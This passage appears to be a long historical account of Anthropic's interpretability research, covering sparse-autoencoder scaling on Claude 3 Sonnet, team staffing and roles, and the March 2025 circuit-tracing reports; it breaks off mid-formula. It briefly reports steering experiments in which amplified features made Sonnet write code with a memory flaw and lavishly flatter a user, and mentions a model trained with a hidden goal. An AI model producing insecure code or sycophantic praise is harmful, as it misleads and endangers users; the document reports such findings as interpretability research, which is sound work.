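A companion note by Jack Lindsey and four colleagues examined how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between more features and longer training. The computing power needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so increasing one means reducing the other. The researchers trained many autoencoders on a four-layer model, varied both numbers, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of computing power. Trends from these small runs, called scaling laws, could then guide larger ones.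 The researchers warned that the relationship between the loss and the usefulness of the features was imperfect and might break down at sufficient scale.

Less than four weeks later, the team published its report on Claude 3 Sonnet, which cited the April recipe instead of repeating it. This kept the report shorter and let other groups use the method before they saw the results. However, the team had asked readers to treat the April note like remarks at a lab meeting, and anyone who wants to repeat the larger study has to rely on it.

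Tom Henighan's essay in the same issue discusses caloric theory, which held that heat is a weightless substance that repels itself and so flows from hot objects to cold ones. The theory was wrong, but it explained many of the measurements of its time, and Sadi Carnot used it to work out the principle that still underlies the theory of heat engines. Henighan thought that experiments might well disprove the superposition hypothesis one day, but argued that it could still lead to useful safety methods and to discoveries that outlast it. The dispute over superposition in 2026 makes his caution look sensible. But the comparison can't show that superposition resembles caloric theory rather than one of the many wrong theories that produced nothing useful.

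In the section on other groups' research, five team members discussed a result that was unfavorable to their main tool, the autoencoder. Wes Gurnee, who later co-wrote notes for the series, had replaced the internal activity of GPT-2, a small language model, with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The errors in the reconstruction disturbed the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Elsewhere in the issue, Lindsey reported more encouraging evidence. Changing the strength of individual features affected a model's predictions more than comparable changes in other directions.

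Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had found that language models keep track of who has which property partly through abstract markers such as "the first person named". The reviewers also mentioned an unpublished finding by Catherine Olsson at Anthropic, of neurons that respond to the first name in a text, whatever the name is.

### Fellows and editors in 2026

Two of the three issues in 2026 present projects from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds and mentors researchers from outside the company. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations for researchers to read. To address this, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in the June issue of *Circuits Updates*, averaged the model's activity over each message and trained an autoencoder on the averages. An AI judge preferred the resulting features 77% of the time as a complete description of a message. But the features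 were worse for picking out the right message from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for an ordinary autoencoder.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Their note mostly points to a longer post, with code and an online demonstration. The June note likewise summarizes a full paper. In April 2024, by contrast, the team published the recipe itself in the Update.

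The May and June 2026 notes each list an editor, a practice that goes back at least to July 2024. Colleagues often take turns writing and editing. Nick Turner co-wrote the May note, which Harish Kamath edited, and then edited the June note, which Kamath co-wrote. One note from July 2024 lists Joshua Batson as both an author and the editor. These editors can make a note clearer and catch mistakes, but they are not independent reviewers.

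### Looking closely at examples

Many of the notes rely on closely examined examples rather than measurements across a large sample. In March 2024, Olah and Jermyn defended this as legitimate evidence in a young field in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They pointed out that biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count them. Researchers in a mature science often have a few known theories to compare and can choose a number that will decide between them. Interpretability researchers don't yet know which theories to consider, and a single number is unlikely to suggest a new one.

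Olah and Jermyn criticized papers that measure something very carefully without showing that it tracks the property of interest. Their example from the team's own work was the tanh penalty, whose numbers looked promising until researchers read the text on which the features were active.

Olah and Jermyn proposed a test they called the signal of structure. Under this test, an observation is trustworthy if it contains a pattern too complex to be noise or to come from the instrument or some other source. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass. They would show something real even if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out. Olah and Jermyn also acknowledged that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with this kind of research. For instance, some methods for explaining image-recognition networks produce striking pictures that mostly reproduce the original image and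 may reveal little about the network.

One clear example is enough to show that a network can contain a certain pattern, however long the researchers searched for it. One example doesn't show how common the pattern is or whether a feature's label is reliable, because the choice of examples affects both. The team made this distinction in January 2024, when it listed features from an eight-layer model. It warned that the list was not a random sample, because it had been looking for features relevant to safety. It also compared the labels to a biologist's field notes.

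In the same issue, the team described autoencoders trained on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Many features matched a particular way of drawing a digit, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the networks used these features or the autoencoders had just grouped similar drawings together.

In July 2024, three researchers tested the labels of four features that the team had showcased two months earlier. Passages that activate a feature show whether its label fits those passages, but not how often the feature misses the concept elsewhere. The researchers therefore had Claude search 160,000 short passages for each concept, then checked whether the feature responded. They had too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to judge that feature. The labels of the other three fit imperfectly, and there was some evidence that several features divide a broad topic among them.

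In a May note in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) present both chosen examples and a wider test. They began with two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the color of grass to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The features' connections to later features explained the difference by showing that the second was mainly about numerical color codes. The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which one in each group would change the model's answer. They scored the guesses from 0 (perfect) to 1, with random guessing averaging 0.5. Given only the passages on which each feature was most active, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the connections improved this to 0.381, a much smaller benefit than the green example suggests.

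## Scaling sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet: research as an engineering project

Between October 2023 and May 2024, the team scaled sparse autoencoders from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet. The mathematics changed little, and much of the effort went into software for collecting, moving and displaying far more data than the team had handled before. A long contributions statement lists who wrote the software.

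### Why the team made scaling its priority

In *Towards Monosemanticity* ("monosemantic" means having a single meaning), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity. They concentrated on one with 4,096 features, which had separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, among others. An evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

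The team had also tried to build models without superposition, which would have made autoencoders unnecessary. It trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Features can't overlap in such a model, but the neurons still mixed unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and must predict the next word after each of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which are all followed by different words. Training penalizes the model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training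 therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. The researchers concluded that they would have to separate the features in models that were already trained.

The team chose sparse autoencoders over more sophisticated dictionary learning methods partly because autoencoders can learn from very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover patterns that the model itself couldn't use. An autoencoder is built much like the layer of neurons it is applied to, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model is. More training data made the features look sharper, which was another reason to try larger runs.

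Sparse autoencoders had worked on a one-layer model, but a model that small poses no danger. According to Templeton and colleagues, a major concern in 2023 was that the method might not scale to the most capable models and so could never contribute to AI safety in practice. When the team announced its results that October, it wrote that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science. In 2024 Anthropic published a post on the subject, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary for businesses by OwnYourAI.com, the post's main point was that large-scale engineering becomes the main bottleneck to understanding models as they grow.

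### Collecting and shuffling the data

The team first had to choose where in Sonnet to record. In 2023 it had recorded neurons, but for Sonnet it recorded the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is a running total that each layer takes as input and adds to. It has fewer numbers than a layer has neurons, so training on it takes less compute. The team chose the middle of the model because it expected to find abstract concepts there. Hoagy Cunningham checked that the switch to the residual stream worked for Sonnet's design. Cunningham was the first author of an independent 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues had cited.

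The software ran text through Sonnet and saved a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). The autoencoder used each list only once, so training it for longer required proportionally more data. Even the one-layer project had involved about 4 trillion numbers (8 billion lists of 512). Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long Sonnet's lists are. If each had 4,096 numbers of two bytes, a billion lists would fill about 8 terabytes. Anthropic's job advertisement for the team listed a pipeline to collect and shuffle "petabytes of transformer activations" (thousands of terabytes) as a typical project.

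The lists are produced in reading order, so neighboring lists usually come from the same document. An autoencoder trained in that order might train on thousands of examples from a court case and then thousands from a cookbook, and each adjustment would skew it toward the latest document. Shuffling the lists prevents this, and Anthropic included it in the April 2024 training recipe.

A dataset of many terabytes is too large to shuffle in a computer's memory, and fetching the lists from disk one by one in random order would be extremely slow. A common solution is to shuffle in two passes. Many machines read the data in order and send each list to a randomly chosen file. Each machine then loads one file at a time, small enough to fit in memory, and shuffles it. Jonathan Marcus, with help from Tom Conerly, built a shuffle for the Sonnet project that could handle growing datasets. In a recorded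 discussion that Strad summarizes in *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, the researchers said that shuffling had taken up more and more of the time each experiment needed, until it made sense to stop and redesign it.

### Training autoencoders too large for one processor

The autoencoders for small models had fit on a single GPU, a type of processor used to train neural networks. The largest one in the 2023 study had about 134 million adjustable numbers, because it used 512 to detect each of its 131,072 features and another 512 to write each one back. If Sonnet's internal activations were lists of 4,096 numbers, its largest autoencoder would have about 275 billion adjustable numbers, far more than one GPU of the time could hold.

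Adly Templeton wrote the code that split the autoencoder across several processors. An autoencoder is fairly easy to split because its output is the sum of what each feature adds. Each processor can store a share of the features and add up their contributions. The processors then need to exchange only these partial sums, rather than the activity of millions of features.

Runs of this size are too expensive for much trial and error. Jack Lindsey, Conerly and Tom Henighan therefore planned them with scaling laws, the method from Lindsey's April 2024 note. With the best choice of size and training time, the loss fell approximately as a power law:

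loss ≈ a × C⁻ᵇ

C is the computing power, and a and b are constants estimated from the runs. Each doubling of computing power lowers the loss by the same percentage. The best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, although Templeton and colleagues warned that this might change with larger budgets. They used the trends to choose the length of the largest run, and a similar trend to choose the size of each adjustment.

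### Making the features visible

To let researchers see what each feature responds to, the team collected the passages on which it was most active and random samples from several lower levels of activity. Templeton, Marcus and Conerly rewrote the software to do this for millions of features. Brian Chen and Adam Pearce built the pages that display the results. The passages came from public research datasets rather than Anthropic's own training data.

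Nobody could read all of these pages, so the researchers needed ways to search. They usually entered a prompt about a concept and looked at the most active features, but many of those related to punctuation or grammar. They got better results by comparing several prompts and excluding features that were also active on unrelated ones. For example, when they showed the model a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and removed the features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the bridge feature came first.

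These steps had to run in order, since training can't start until the shuffle has finished and displays require a trained autoencoder. Marcus built a system, based on a prototype by Henighan, that started the jobs in that order. Conerly persuaded the team to train a standard set of autoencoders regularly, so that they could compare new ideas against it fairly and notice bugs introduced by accident, like the ghost grads bug.

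According to Strad, the researchers had to decide for each piece of code whether to write it quickly and throw it away or spend time making it fast and reliable. They couldn't rely on the usual standards of academia or software companies, because they were trying neither to produce as many papers as possible nor to ship a finished product. Templeton once organized a code cleanup that nine colleagues joined.

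Other groups have since had to do similar work. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes in *interpretability infra at frontier scale* what it built to study Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

### What the autoencoders found

The team trained three autoencoders on Sonnet's internal activity. In each, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in that activity.

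| Features | Dead at the end of training | Features still active (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest autoencoder had eight times as many features as the middle one but only a little over four times as many live ones. This was disappointing because the training method had left fewer than 1% of features dead in earlier tests. The researchers counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a few of the dead features may have represented very rare concepts. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

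Templeton and colleagues were most interested in features that might matter for safety, including ones for deception, flattery, biological weapons and security flaws in code. To test what such a feature does, they split Sonnet's activity into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They fixed the feature at a chosen value in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and let the model continue. When they set the feature for unsafe code to five times its highest observed value, Sonnet wrote a short program that reserved one byte too little memory, a classic security flaw, whereas it wrote the program correctly without the change. When they turned up a feature for flattery in the same way, Sonnet responded to a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" by calling them an unmatched genius.

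These experiments show that the features can influence the model, but the researchers usually had to push a feature beyond its normal range to get an interesting result. Values around 100 times the feature's maximum typically produced nonsense. The researchers also cautioned that having a deception feature doesn't make a model deceptive. Sonnet was surely trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots, so it would be odd if it had no way to represent them. The researchers wrote that they had found features that seemed plausibly useful for safety, without showing that any were.

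A simpler method can also change a model's behavior. Researchers record the model's activity on a text about a concept and on one that isn't, subtract the second from the first, and add the difference to the model's activity when it processes other text. Lindsey tried this in seven cases where changing a feature had worked. It worked about as well in two and failed in five. But each test used only one or two examples of the concept, and the report acknowledges that the simpler method might do as well or better with more. A clearer advantage of the autoencoder is that researchers can use it to find concepts they hadn't thought of in advance.

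In another experiment, which pointed toward the team's later work, the researchers asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off features one at a time to see which mattered for the answer, "Sacramento". The most important included features for Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers. The researchers would have missed some of these if they had looked only at the most active features, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th.

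Switching off every feature in turn is slow, so Emmanuel Ameisen added a way to estimate all the effects at once from how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in each feature. On two test prompts, these estimates correlated with the measured effects at about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for how active the features were. The researchers called the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

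### What remained unsolved or undisclosed

The team had no direct measure of success. It could study very precisely how to lower the loss, but a low loss doesn't guarantee interpretable features. The researchers didn't know the right balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features, or how to recognize it. The autoencoders also still weakened active features, a problem the tanh penalty was meant to fix.

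The list of features was also far from complete. The autoencoders were trained only on text, none of it in the dialogue format Claude uses with customers, so they may have missed features that matter mainly in conversation. Many features still responded to images, a sign that they could apply well beyond the data used to find them.

The researchers considered it a more fundamental problem that a model may spread one feature across several layers, because an autoencoder trained on the residual stream at a single point can't capture what later layers add. Even a complete list of features would leave much unexplained, including what determines which earlier words attention heads use. The list would also be too long for people to study without automated help. The researchers also acknowledged that the theory of features and superposition behind the project had not been tested much.

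The team used cross-layer transcoders for its next large project. These imitate the computations of a model's layers, whereas sparse autoencoders reconstruct its activity at one point. Ameisen and colleagues used the transcoders to build attribution graphs. A single transcoder feature can contribute to several layers, which addresses the problem of features spread across the model.

Anthropic withheld Sonnet's size, the units on certain plots, and the model's real tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The researchers used a simplified tokenizer instead.

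Readers of the 2023 report could work out that the autoencoders had between 1 and 256 times as many features as the layer had neurons. For Sonnet, readers can't make a similar comparison or calculate how large the autoencoders were, so the memory figures above rest on an assumed list length. Because of the simplified tokenizer, the pieces of text highlighted in the displays may not match the pieces Sonnet processed. But most of these omissions concern the model rather than the method, so other groups could use the April recipe to train autoencoders on their own models.

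### Who did the work

The arXiv version of the report, posted in 2026, has 26 authors, more than the 18 people on the team in May 2024. The contributions statement lists who did each task, including who drew each kind of diagram. The table below sorts these credits into six kinds of work. It includes supporting roles but omits the code cleanup.

| Work | Authors |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure: running jobs, handling data, splitting autoencoders, changing the model's activity | Ameisen, Bricken, Chen, Citro, Conerly, Cunningham, Henighan, Jones, Marcus, Rees, Templeton |
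| Algorithms: the training method and scaling laws | Bricken, Conerly, Cunningham, Henighan, Lindsey, Marcus, Templeton |
| Analysis: finding, testing and explaining features | Ameisen, Batson, Bricken, Chen, Citro, Cunningham, Durmus, Freeman, Hume, Jermyn, Lindsey, MacDiarmid, McDougall, Mosconi, Olah, Pearce, Sumers, Tamkin, Templeton, Turner |
| Interface: feature displays, research tools and diagrams | Ameisen, Bricken, Carter, Chen, Citro, Conerly, Cunningham, Henighan, Jermyn, Lindsey, Marcus, Olah, Pearce, Templeton, Turner |
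| Writing | Ameisen, Batson, Bricken, Chen, Conerly, Cunningham, Jermyn, Lindsey, Olah, Turner |
| Leadership: the team, the project or a section of the report | Batson, Carter, Conerly, Henighan, Jermyn, Olah |

Sixteen of the 26 did more than one kind of work. Six of the seven people who worked on the algorithms also built infrastructure, as did half of the writers. Trenton Bricken, for example, proposed changing the penalty, which became the most important part of the April recipe. Bricken also made the software accept images, built a tool to find images that activate a feature, used Claude to test how interpretable the features were, and helped write up the results. Of the ten people who did only one kind of work, eight did analysis, and most of those eight looked for safety-relevant features.

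This fits Strad, where the researchers say that engineers and scientists on the team work closely together and that a broad range of skills is often worth more than deep expertise in one. But the statement doesn't show how much time anyone spent on a task, and it lists someone who helped with one diagram in the same row as the people who built the feature browser.

The author order suggests that the team valued engineering highly. Templeton and Conerly are listed first, as equal contributors, and most of their credits are for infrastructure and algorithms. Marcus, listed third, built much of the data pipeline. Neither Templeton nor Marcus has a writing credit, although in many fields the first author is expected to write most of the paper. Olah wrote the introduction, the discussion and the review of related research, and gave high-level guidance. Henighan led the project and Shan Carter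 managed the team. Giving each section of the report a coordinator divided the project into parts that a few people could run.

The team credited colleagues elsewhere in the company differently than in 2021. The people who trained Sonnet and ran the computing cluster appear in the acknowledgments, by team rather than by name, and not as co-authors. It was still not entirely clear who counted as an author. Templeton and colleagues' suggested citation lists only 22 names and omits Alex Tamkin, Esin Durmus, Tristan Hume and Francesco Mosconi, whom the contributions statement credits with finding safety-relevant features.

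## Headcount, roles and leadership since 2023

In April 2024, a month before the Sonnet report came out, the interpretability team had 17 members. The figure comes from an Anthropic staffing note, signed by Chris Olah, Shan Carter, Adam Jermyn, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan, for people considering a career in the field. The team had hired ten people in 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially in 2024 and into 2025. The five authors also estimated that mechanistic interpretability had "perhaps 50" full-time positions altogether.

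On these figures the team held 34% of the field's jobs. The 17 is reliable because the authors were counting their own colleagues, but the 50 is a guess that includes jobs at other employers. If the field had 40 jobs, the team's share was 43%, and if it had 70, the share was 24%. The estimate also leaves out people without a full-time job in the field, such as students, so the team made up a smaller share of the people doing this research than of the jobs. Emmanuel Ameisen, a member of the team, said in a Latent Space podcast interview, *The Utility of Interpretability*, that many papers come out of research training programs, since people can study small open models without a large computing cluster.

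Most of the team's 17 members were new. If all ten people hired in 2023 had stayed, at most seven had joined earlier. This was normal at Anthropic, which grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. The team made up less than 6% of the company.

### Estimating the team's size after May 2024

The team had 18 members in May 2024, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a count since, though it called the team "fast-growing" in later job advertisements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers the whole company, and companies rarely give the size of such a small group in these filings. Some wikis put the team at about 50 people without citing a source. That is also the staffing note's estimate for the entire field in 2024, so somebody may have confused the two.

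Author lists can overstate the team's size because they include helpers from other teams, or understate it because they omit members busy with other work. Both happened in spring 2024, when the headcount is known. Thirteen people signed notes in the April Circuits Update, when the team had 17 members. The Sonnet report has 26 authors, but the team had 18 members in May.

One of the March 2025 reports has 27 authors. If the ratio of authors to team members was the same as for the Sonnet report, the team had about 19 members by then, although it had planned a year of substantial growth. It may have hired fewer people than it expected, or more of its members may have been working on other things.

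Comparisons with other companies are even rougher. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, described the strategy of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025. Anthropic's team was probably larger, but a strategy post needs fewer authors than a big technical project, so the difference between eight authors and Anthropic's 27 is weak evidence of how much larger.

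Headcount would also have been a weaker measure of how much work was getting done in 2026 than in 2024, because AI agents were doing a growing share of it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees by August. They also found that a smaller share of the company's technical hires were junior, and that hiring managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgment rather than technical expertise in one area. These results are for Anthropic as a whole, and the interpretability team may differ. A count of the team's employees would also leave out the outside researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

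### Three subteams and a working group

In April 2024 the team had three main subteams, for dictionary learning, attention and circuits. Judging by the names, the first worked on sparse autoencoders, the second on how a model uses earlier words, and the third on how a model's parts work together to produce an answer.

That month Olah and Jermyn announced a smaller working group that would try to design models that are easier to interpret. One obstacle was layer normalization, a step that rescales a model's internal numbers to a standard size. The scaling depends on all the numbers, which makes it hard to calculate how much any one feature contributed to the result. The team had spent years trying to get rid of this step, and had also tried a different type of neuron, SoLU, but decided it wasn't the right approach. A company has to make such design choices before training a model, so the working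 group belonged to both the interpretability team and the pretraining team, which runs the first and longest stage of training. Its members sometimes worked on other projects for either team.

Anthropic's job advertisement *Team Manager, Interpretability* probably dates from early 2024, since it lists the October 2023 report among the team's notable publications but not the Sonnet report. It mentions three subteams and explains how Anthropic wanted to run them. A growing subteam needed someone to lead its research, engineering, projects and people, and Anthropic believed that one person couldn't keep doing all four. It preferred to pair a technical lead, who set the research direction, with a manager, who looked after staff and schedules. The manager would also run hiring and improve routines such as research reviews, reading groups and code reviews. Anthropic added that some pairs had divided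 the work differently and done well.

Much less is known about the structure since then. The circuits group still existed in some form in 2025, when the host of Batson's Stanford lecture *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* said that Batson "leads the circuits effort" at Anthropic. The work on model design also continued. In job advertisements from March 2025 or later, Anthropic still described it as a joint project with the pretraining team. It is unclear what happened to the dictionary learning and attention subteams. In December 2026 Lindsey sorted the team's work by topic, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behavior, but these topics may not correspond to subteams.

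### Scientists, engineers and managers

Anthropic has advertised three main kinds of job on the team: *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, *Research Engineer, Interpretability* and *Research Manager, Interpretability*. The versions of these listings compared here all mention the March 2025 reports, so they date from that month or later.

| | Research scientist | Research engineer | Research manager |
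|---|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Develop methods, design and run experiments, analyze features and circuits, build infrastructure, communicate results | Carry out and analyze experiments, make them run reliably at large scale, build tools for the team and for other safety researchers | Plan projects with a research lead, hire and coach staff, keep work on schedule, report to the company's leadership |
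| Experience | A strong record of research in any field and some work on interpretability | At least 5 to 10 years of building software and some part in AI research | At least 2 to 5 years of managing, a record of leading highly technical teams, and a background in AI or a related field |
| Annual salary | $315,000 to $560,000 | $315,000 to $560,000 | $340,000 to $425,000 |

Scientists and engineers on the team come from different backgrounds but do much of the same work. Anthropic expects scientists to build infrastructure and engineers to analyze experiments. It tells applicants for the scientist job that everyone writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results. It also looks for scientists who like writing up their results, even negative ones.

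One of Anthropic's sample projects for engineers is Garcon, the tool for looking inside large models. Nelson Elhage, who wrote it in 2021, was also one of the three core research contributors to the team's first report.

The salary range is the same for scientists and engineers, which suggests Anthropic values them about equally. But the range spans $245,000, so one group could still earn much less on average. The range also excludes equity (shares in the company), which is part of the pay.

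Ameisen's career is an example of how people move between these jobs. With a background in applied machine learning, Ameisen worked at Anthropic on fine-tuning, the further training of models before release, then joined the interpretability team and became first author of *Circuit Tracing*. The podcast's host, who thought research looked more valuable than engineering, asked how hard it was for an engineer to "jump the wall". Ameisen answered that the two are not separate skill sets, and that getting an experiment to run and interpreting it correctly is usually harder than having the idea. Few researchers can hand an idea to an assistant and come back three months later for the result. The most productive people test their own ideas quickly, which is largely a matter of engineering.

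The researchers in the discussion that Strad summarizes described the team similarly. Anthropic tells applicants on its company-wide recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that all its papers have engineers among the authors, often as first author. About half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined. The Sonnet report fits this description, since its first two authors were credited mostly for infrastructure and algorithms.

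All these accounts come from people with a reason to make the jobs sound attractive, and podcasts rarely interview engineers who tried to move into research and failed. On the same page, Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews. It apparently tests engineering and research applicants differently, even if it gives them similar work afterwards.

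The manager's job became more technical. In early 2024 Anthropic wanted at least two years of experience in managing people and treated a year of technical experience as a bonus. Later it wanted managers who had led highly technical teams, had a background in AI or a related field, and would maintain a deep understanding of the research. It also gave them a larger role in setting the team's direction. But the maximum salary fell from $485,000 to $425,000, well below the maximum for scientists and engineers, so good researchers had no financial reason to become managers. Anthropic had earlier slowed its hiring of managers, inviting applicants to leave their details for when it was recruiting more actively. By the time the maximum salary had fallen, it had no openings for managers on the team, though it was still hiring scientists and engineers.

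The jobs also became more concentrated in San Francisco. In 2024 Anthropic advertised the scientist job in San Francisco, London, New York and Seattle, and allowed remote work with some travel. In the later version the job is in San Francisco, with remote work only for exceptional candidates. Managers have to be in the San Francisco office three days a week.

In a 2026 version of the engineer advertisement, Anthropic told applicants that engineering and infrastructure "have become a bottleneck". The team had named engineering as its next main obstacle in October 2023, so more than two years of hiring had not removed the problem. Anthropic now also used interpretability in safety audits of its newest models, "with real deadlines". Delays matter more for an audit than for an exploratory experiment, because an audit may have to be finished before a model's release. The company welcomed engineers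 who had never worked on interpretability, because the infrastructure is similar to what a commercial language model needs. This widens the pool of candidates, but the team must compete for them with other groups that train or run large models.

AI agents might ease the shortage, since they can write much of the code, but Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents produce more, people's capacity to check the work becomes the limit. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Ameisen's remark that few researchers can hand over an idea and wait for the result may already be out of date, but somebody still has to judge whether the experiment was good.

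### Who leads the team

Chris Olah's position is the best documented. Anthropic called Olah the team's research lead in job advertisements both before and after March 2025. In the later manager advertisement, Anthropic described the research lead the manager would work with as an "individual contributor", meaning an employee who doesn't manage others. If this applies to Olah, he leads the team's research without formally managing anyone.

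Olah also has influence as one of Anthropic's co-founders. The company said in its S-1 that all seven co-founders would initially be the only members of a separate company, whose special share would carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The share would not carry those votes in the election of the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who make up a majority of the board. Few industrial research teams have a leader in such a position, and this may help explain why Anthropic supported long-term research of uncertain commercial value.

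Shan Carter, who had founded Distill with Olah, managed the team in 2024, according to the contributions statement in the Sonnet report. Olah gave the project high-level guidance. Their roles match Anthropic's advertisement that year, which described a technical lead paired with a manager. It is not known how long Carter held the post.

Tom Henighan, another engineer who moved into a leading research role, helped build the company's infrastructure and run its computing cluster in 2021, and by 2024 was leading the Sonnet project. The contributions statement also credits Jermyn, Batson and Tom Conerly with leading parts of the work. All five people who signed the staffing note have leadership credits there, so they were probably the group that ran the team. It is unclear whether Henighan, Jermyn and Batson each led one of the three subteams. Only Batson's connection with circuits has any support,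 and that evidence dates from a year later.

Batson trained in pure mathematics and had worked on genomics and computational microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute. Formal titles are a poor guide to Batson's role. *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), a podcast episode from the same spring as the lecture, describes Batson only as a research scientist. But in it Batson mentions having "commissioned" one of the experiments in the March 2025 reports, which suggests a role directing other people's work.

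Jack Lindsey was the first of five authors on the April 2024 note on scaling laws and second author of *Circuit Tracing* a year later. In an article that discusses Claude 4, Scientific American described Lindsey as a researcher in mechanistic interpretability and didn't mention a leadership position. In December 2026 Lindsey alone signed the statement of the whole team's priorities. A leader would normally write such a statement, but a senior member could too, so the signature doesn't show that Lindsey had replaced Olah as research lead.

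Below this level, the people doing the research changed a great deal. *Toy Models of Superposition* had five core research contributors in 2022, and only one of them, Tristan Hume, was among the Sonnet report's 26 authors less than two years later. Martin Wattenberg was at Harvard, so his absence hardly counts as a departure. Catherine Olsson was still at Anthropic in April 2024, when colleagues mentioned one of Olsson's unpublished findings in the Circuits Update. Other people had therefore taken over the main project, but the earlier group had not necessarily left the company.

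Some people left for a competitor. Neel Nanda, a core contributor to the first two reports, and Callum McDougall, a co-author of the Sonnet report, were among the eight people who wrote Google DeepMind's strategy post in December 2025. Some newer contributors, such as Hoagy Cunningham and Wes Gurnee, had studied sparse autoencoders elsewhere before they arrived.

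## The two reports of March 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku: what the long interactive form does

On March 27, 2025, the team published two reports about the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues explain how to make attribution graphs, the team's diagrams of how features influence one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (the Biology report), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues use these graphs to study how Haiku does things like write rhymes and refuse dangerous requests. Each report has more than 140,000 characters, or at least 20,000 words.

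### Why there are two reports

| | *Circuit Tracing* | The Biology report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain and test the method | Use the method to study a commercial model |
| Worked cases | 3 | 10 |
| First author | Ameisen | Lindsey, the lead contributor |
| Authors | 27 | The same 27 |
| Main contributors | 8 | The same 8 |
| Models studied | An 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mainly Claude 3.5 Haiku |

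The two reports serve different readers. Ameisen and colleagues give researchers who want to build attribution graphs themselves the equations, the training details and measurements of how often the method goes wrong, with only a few cases as illustrations. People who want to know what happens inside Claude can start with the ten cases in the Biology report, which also include translation, medical diagnosis, made-up answers and a model trained to have a hidden goal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compare the method to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it, and on this view the second report is also the main test of the first.

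The Biology report describes the method's weaknesses briefly and refers readers to *Circuit Tracing* for the full account. The case on addition is also divided between the two reports, so anyone who reads only the Biology report misses part of each discussion.

### Adding 36 and 59

The addition case shows what a reader can do with the figures. The researchers gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered 95.

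The reader first sees a simplified diagram. Each box stands for a group of features with a similar role, and each arrow shows one group affecting another. One chain of boxes estimates the size of the answer. Features for "add something near 57" lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". Another chain works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for adding two such numbers, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

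Moving the mouse over a box shows its features. For addition, the researchers could show exactly what each feature does by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and drawing the feature's activity as a grid, with one number along each side. A feature that responds to the size of the sum makes a diagonal stripe. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 makes a regular pattern of dots, since only 200 of the 10,000 sums fit.

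The reader can also look at passages from public text collections on which the feature is active. Many don't look like addition problems. One is a table of astronomical measurements, and another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year comes next. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the publication year, 1995. The researchers noticed such passages while inspecting the feature and then tested whether it affected the model's predictions there. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

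Next, the reader can open the attribution graph, click on a feature and follow its connections, or edges. The size of an edge is

a × w

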